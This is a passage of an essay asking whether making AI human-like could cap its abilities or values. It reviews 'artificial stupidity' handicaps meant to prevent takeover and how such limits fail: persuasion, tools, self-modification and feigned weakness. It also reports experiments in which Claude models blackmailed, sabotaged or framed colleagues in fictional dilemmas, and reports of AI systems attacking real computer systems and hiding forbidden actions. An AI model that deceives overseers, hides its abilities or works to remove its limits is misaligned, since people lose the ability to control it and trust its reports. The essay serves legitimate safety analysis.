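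Voting can't explain this, because researchers had built many results on the assumption that the hypothesis was true, so the most common view in the models' training text was wrong. No expert had written down the answer for a model to select, either. The machines did better on this problem than any person had, although people could follow the result once they had it. According to Fortnow, researchers published simpler proofs within days. Deutsch would expect this of minds that differ in what they have discovered but not in what they can understand.

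People and machines are more evenly matched at forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

Two seasons of near-ties are too few to tell whether machines have stopped at human level, as the limit claim predicts, or only paused there. A stop or pause could also have other causes. Some events are unpredictable, so the best forecasters may already be fairly close to the highest possible score. Forecasting also offers less practice than mathematics, because a system must either wait to learn whether it was right or practise on past events without accidentally learning how they turned out.

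### Human data and human design

The mathematical results refute one version of the limit claim, which counts a machine as human-like in the relevant respect if it learned from human writing. By that standard, the most capable language models would be human-like machines with some achievements above the human range. A defender could reply that the models' later training makes them no longer count as human-like, but would then have to give up the idea that human data impose the limit. People also learn from others first and then improve by practice, as these models do.

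But this evidence doesn't refute the claim that a limit comes from the human *design*, because language models don't have that design and fall far short of the Common Model. A defender of the claim could even say that language models surpassed us because they are unlike us. The poor record of people-like software such as Soar is weak evidence for this, because language models have had far more data, computing power and money.

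A fairer test, which nobody has run, would give a system with a human-like architecture the same advantages. Its designers would train it on as much experience as it could use and reward it for success instead of for matching human times and errors.

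## Could designers use human-likeness as a limit, and would it last?

Designers could also keep a machine at human level on purpose. Video game developers already do something similar. A computer-controlled gunman could hit the player with every shot, so programmers make the first one miss. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) propose using such handicaps in AGI. Their machine would be generally intelligent but no more capable than an average person, so people could keep control of it.

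### Giving a machine human limits

Trazzi and Yampolskiy estimate that a brain stores at most about 10¹⁵ bits, counting one bit for each connection between neurons. A computer with that much storage could hold more than 10,000 copies of the English Wikipedia, whose compressed text took up about 12 gigabytes, and could look up any line exactly. A machine with human-sized storage could therefore hold far more knowledge than a person. To keep the machine from storing the whole encyclopedia, Trazzi and Yampolskiy treat anything above 10 gigabytes as unsafe. Even that limit now looks too high, because Qwen3-8B, the small language model in one of the emotion experiments, can answer questions on far more subjects than any one person can, and its roughly eight billion settings fit into 8 gigabytes at one byte each.

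The machine would hold two or three pointers in working memory, each giving the location of an item in long-term memory, and would retrieve those items more slowly than a person does. Designers would also make it take as long as people do to process a complex image, which is up to a tenth of a second. The time it takes to choose would follow Hick's law, a finding from the 1950s that people's decision time increases by the same amount each time the number of equally likely options doubles. If designers set that amount at 0.2 seconds, the machine would take 0.6 seconds to choose among 8 options and 2 seconds to choose among 1,024.

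Trazzi and Yampolskiy would also give the machine some human biases:

- The planning fallacy, which makes people underestimate how long their plans will take, would stop the machine from planning a successful takeover.
- Functional fixedness, the habit of using objects only in the usual way, would stop it from hacking things or turning them into weapons.
- Status quo bias would make it prefer doing nothing to changing the world.
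- The spotlight effect, which makes people overestimate how closely others are watching them, would make it behave the same whether or not anyone was supervising it.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy warn that designers should add biases with caution, because some can lead to irrational behaviour. Biases can also make a machine more dangerous. People often start plans whose difficulty they underestimate. A machine with the same bias might attempt a takeover, and even a failed attempt could kill people. Trazzi and Yampolskiy hope confirmation bias would strengthen the machine's belief that it should help humans, but the bias would strengthen the opposite belief just as well.

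None of these limits would hold if the machine could rewrite itself or buy more computing power online. Trazzi and Yampolskiy would therefore forbid it to change its own code, and perhaps encrypt the code. They think the machine could not talk people into removing the limits, because it would be no more persuasive than a human. But ordinary fraudsters talk employees into handing over passwords, so human-level persuasion may be enough to get the limits removed.

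### Which kinds of superintelligence would this prevent?

The limits would do most to prevent what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence, a human-like mind run faster.

| Limit | Speed | Collective | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer operations per second, added delays | Blocks it | Slows each member | Little effect |
| Small storage | Little effect | Makes copying cheaper | Limits knowledge |
| Small working memory | Slows the machine | Little effect | May limit hard reasoning |
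| Human biases | Little effect | Little effect | May limit judgement |
| No self-modification or extra computing | Keeps the other limits in place | Stops the machine from adding members itself | Stops the machine from improving its own design |

The proposal doesn't stop the owners from running many copies. A machine that fits into 10 gigabytes is easy to copy. An ordinary one-terabyte drive could hold a hundred copies, though each would need its own processor to run.

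Trazzi and Yampolskiy admit that a machine held to human speed could still think better than people. The brain evolved for particular tasks, and its methods may be far from the most efficient. Suppose two machines, each limited to the same number of operations per second, have to sort a million names. One compares every name with every other, which takes about 500 billion comparisons. The other uses a standard sorting method that needs about 20 million, so it finishes about 25,000 times sooner.

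A limit on operations keeps a machine at human level only if it uses each operation about as well as a brain does, so they restrict their proposal to machines whose neural networks imitate the parts of the brain. They concede that some other kind of AGI might come first, that a machine under such heavy constraints might not be generally intelligent at all, and that nobody could develop the design into a safe superintelligence.

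A machine may also only appear to have a limit. Turing pointed out that a machine taking his test could make deliberate arithmetic mistakes while still being able to do the sums correctly. The chess network Maia-2 likewise kept much of its hidden skill when it imitated weak players. So a machine that has little memory is safer than one that has only learned to act forgetful.

### Human values without human limits

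Another proposal is to use human-likeness to give a machine good values rather than to limit its ability. Sotala and Yampolskiy survey several versions. These versions share the idea that human values are too complicated for programmers to write as rules, but a machine that learned as people do might acquire them.

Some philosophers hold that people become honest or brave through practice, and a machine that learned in a similar way might develop the same virtues. Other researchers would build moral judgement into a cognitive architecture called LIDA. It contains many small programs, called codelets, each of which detects one feature of a situation. A moral codelet might detect that a plan would hurt someone. It would then join with other codelets to compete for the system's attention against codelets that support the plan.

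Sotala and Yampolskiy consider this approach promising but not very reliable. Nobody knows how human-like a machine would have to be, and a small difference in design might produce values that most people would reject. Even an exact copy of human moral reasoning would not be fully safe, since a few people have reasoned that humanity should die out. In LIDA, good behaviour depends on the right group of codelets winning every time, which would be hard to guarantee after a major change to the system. Sotala and Yampolskiy would have more confidence in a machine designed to work out what people value and act on it, if anyone could make that work, but they think a human-like machine might be easier to build.

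A machine with human-like values need not be limited in ability, because its values affect what it tries to achieve, while its ability affects how often it succeeds. Byrnes's "social-instinct" AGI, for instance, could have human compassion and ten times as many neurons as a person. A machine with a human-sized memory and human speed could still have cruel goals, as some people do.

Limiting a machine's ability might still help keep its human values good. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite experiments in which people who felt powerful cared less about others' suffering and were more willing to ignore social norms. Human kindness developed among people of roughly equal strength, and it may not survive in a mind that no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Designers who copied human values into a far more capable machine might also have to remove the tendency to care less about others when powerful.

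### Training a model's character

Language models provide some evidence on whether a machine can acquire a good character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests that a model learns to simulate many characters from the text it is first trained on, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. If so, developers can partly predict how training will affect a model by asking how the same training would affect a person.

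In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training on older versions of Anthropic's Claude. They placed the models in fictional dilemmas where a model could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a colleague for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of extra training. A token is a word or a piece of a word.

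| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The last row is the most surprising, because the model learned from giving advice to users who faced difficult decisions, and what it learned carried over to situations where the model itself had to act. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave and why, and the rate was 19% without that rewriting.

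Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. Many of the stories showed an AI handling criticism calmly or setting healthy boundaries, because a model's idea of a character comes largely from human psychology. Together, the documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement from the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

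Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. Even after character training, models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, which suggests that they had not fully adopted the character.

Early training can also change what a model learns later. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models given the same training in good behaviour can end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they were trained on beforehand. Good behaviour in the training examples is therefore weak evidence of what a model will do in a new situation.

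By December, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often carries over poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, which covered a few fictional situations and mostly used smaller, older models. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their methods might work less well on more capable models.

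These experiments measured how often a model chose to do something wrong, not how capable it was. A model that never blackmails anyone may still be superhuman at mathematics. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes experiments in which Claude trained models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as violating people's privacy. Claude found a fix for each kind that did not make the models less capable. That is good news for anyone who wants a well-behaved machine, but it means that designers can't rely on a human-like character to keep a machine at human level.

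### Is copying people the wrong goal?

In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) argue that AI researchers should not try to replicate human intelligence. A machine with human psychology could suffer and would probably fear death. They think curiosity is no better a reason to create such a being than boredom is to have a child. They also think that building one to do unpleasant work would be making a slave. If they are right, limiting the machine's memory and judgement would make matters worse.

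This argument depends on whether the machine could have experiences. Dietrich and colleagues do not claim to know, but they think the possibility is enough to make the attempt wrong. They also argue that copying human intelligence would teach scientists little, because nobody can replicate such a complicated system without already knowing how it works. This second argument is less convincing, since brain emulation might not require that knowledge.

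They also doubt that "human intelligence" is definite enough to copy. People who are excellent at science may be poor at making decisions or caring for others, and no one is the best at everything. Designers who wanted to limit a machine to human level would therefore have to decide whose level to use for each ability. Trazzi and Yampolskiy choose the average person, but a machine as good as the average person at everything might be of little use to a hospital or a law firm.

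Dietrich and colleagues would rather have machines that make up for human weaknesses. An autopilot is valuable because its attention doesn't wander, and an AI adviser could help people notice evidence against their own beliefs. That adviser couldn't have the confirmation bias that Trazzi and Yampolskiy would build into an AI. Dietrich and colleagues do want machines to resemble good human team members, who understand what others know, care about shared goals and ask for help when they need it.

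### How a limit might fail

Tools can restore abilities that designers have removed. A machine that can hold only three items in mind would struggle to multiply two 50-digit numbers, but with a calculator it could do so at once. If it had only 10 gigabytes of storage, it could look up facts on the web that it had no room to store. If it had to pause before each choice, it could write a program that compared a million options without pausing.

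Designers could ban these tools, but the machine would then be less useful than an average person with a phone. It would arguably also be less human-like. Dietrich and colleagues point out that people almost always think with help from things like shopping lists and laptops, or from one another. Access to tools would undermine limits on memory and speed more than limits on the quality of thought. A calculator doesn't turn someone who is bad at mathematics into a good mathematician, because they still have to know what to calculate.

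Owners would also have reasons to loosen the limits. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of financial trading, where programs act within fractions of a second and a firm that waited for human approval would lose money. Armed forces face similar pressure, and some missile defence systems already give their operators only a few seconds to accept or reject the computer's plan. A single desperate person might be enough to free a dangerous machine. For example, someone who was dying and cared most about their own survival could rationally do so for a small chance of a cure.

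The temptation to remove the limit depends on how the designer imposes it. If a powerful computer runs the machine at a tenth of its possible speed, the owner could get ten times the output by changing one setting. If the hardware is slow, the owner has to buy more hardware. A limit that comes from the structure of the mind would be even harder to remove, which is why emulated brains may be difficult to improve.

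But a mind that is hard to improve may lose out to one that is easier to improve. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect most developers to want machines with large advantages over people, and a design very unlike the brain may be the best way to get some of those advantages. They think close copies of the human mind would probably be outcompeted. Each copy might stay at human level until employers replaced it with a different kind of machine. The limit on the copies would then last, but it would not protect anyone from more capable machines.

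### Would customers or laws preserve it?

People may prefer a machine they can predict. A manager knows roughly what a tired or overconfident colleague will get wrong, and can check that part of the work. Conjecture's plan to emulate human-like reasoning relies on a similar advantage. Other AI systems are becoming harder to predict. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people learn less about its thinking from what it writes.

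This preference already supports a market for limited game opponents, because one that always wins is no fun. A human-like tutor or companion might sell for similar reasons. But a patient who needs a new drug doesn't care whether the machine that designs it thinks like a person. Buyers would accept a limit where they value the interaction itself, or where an unexpected mistake would do serious damage. Elsewhere they would probably choose the more capable machine and find other ways to check its work.

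Laws could remove the competitive disadvantage by imposing the same limits on every developer. Sotala and Yampolskiy support regulating AGI, but they doubt it will be easy. AGI would be so valuable to companies and armies, and violations so hard to detect, that countries might race to build it anyway. Limits that placed little burden on developers would have a better chance, because even those who did not worry about safety might accept them.

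But if governments could enforce a common limit, they would not need machines to be human-like. They could restrict computing power or forbid the release of systems that score above a certain level on tests. Inspectors can count a company's chips and examine its models, but they have no agreed way to check whether a machine thinks like a person.
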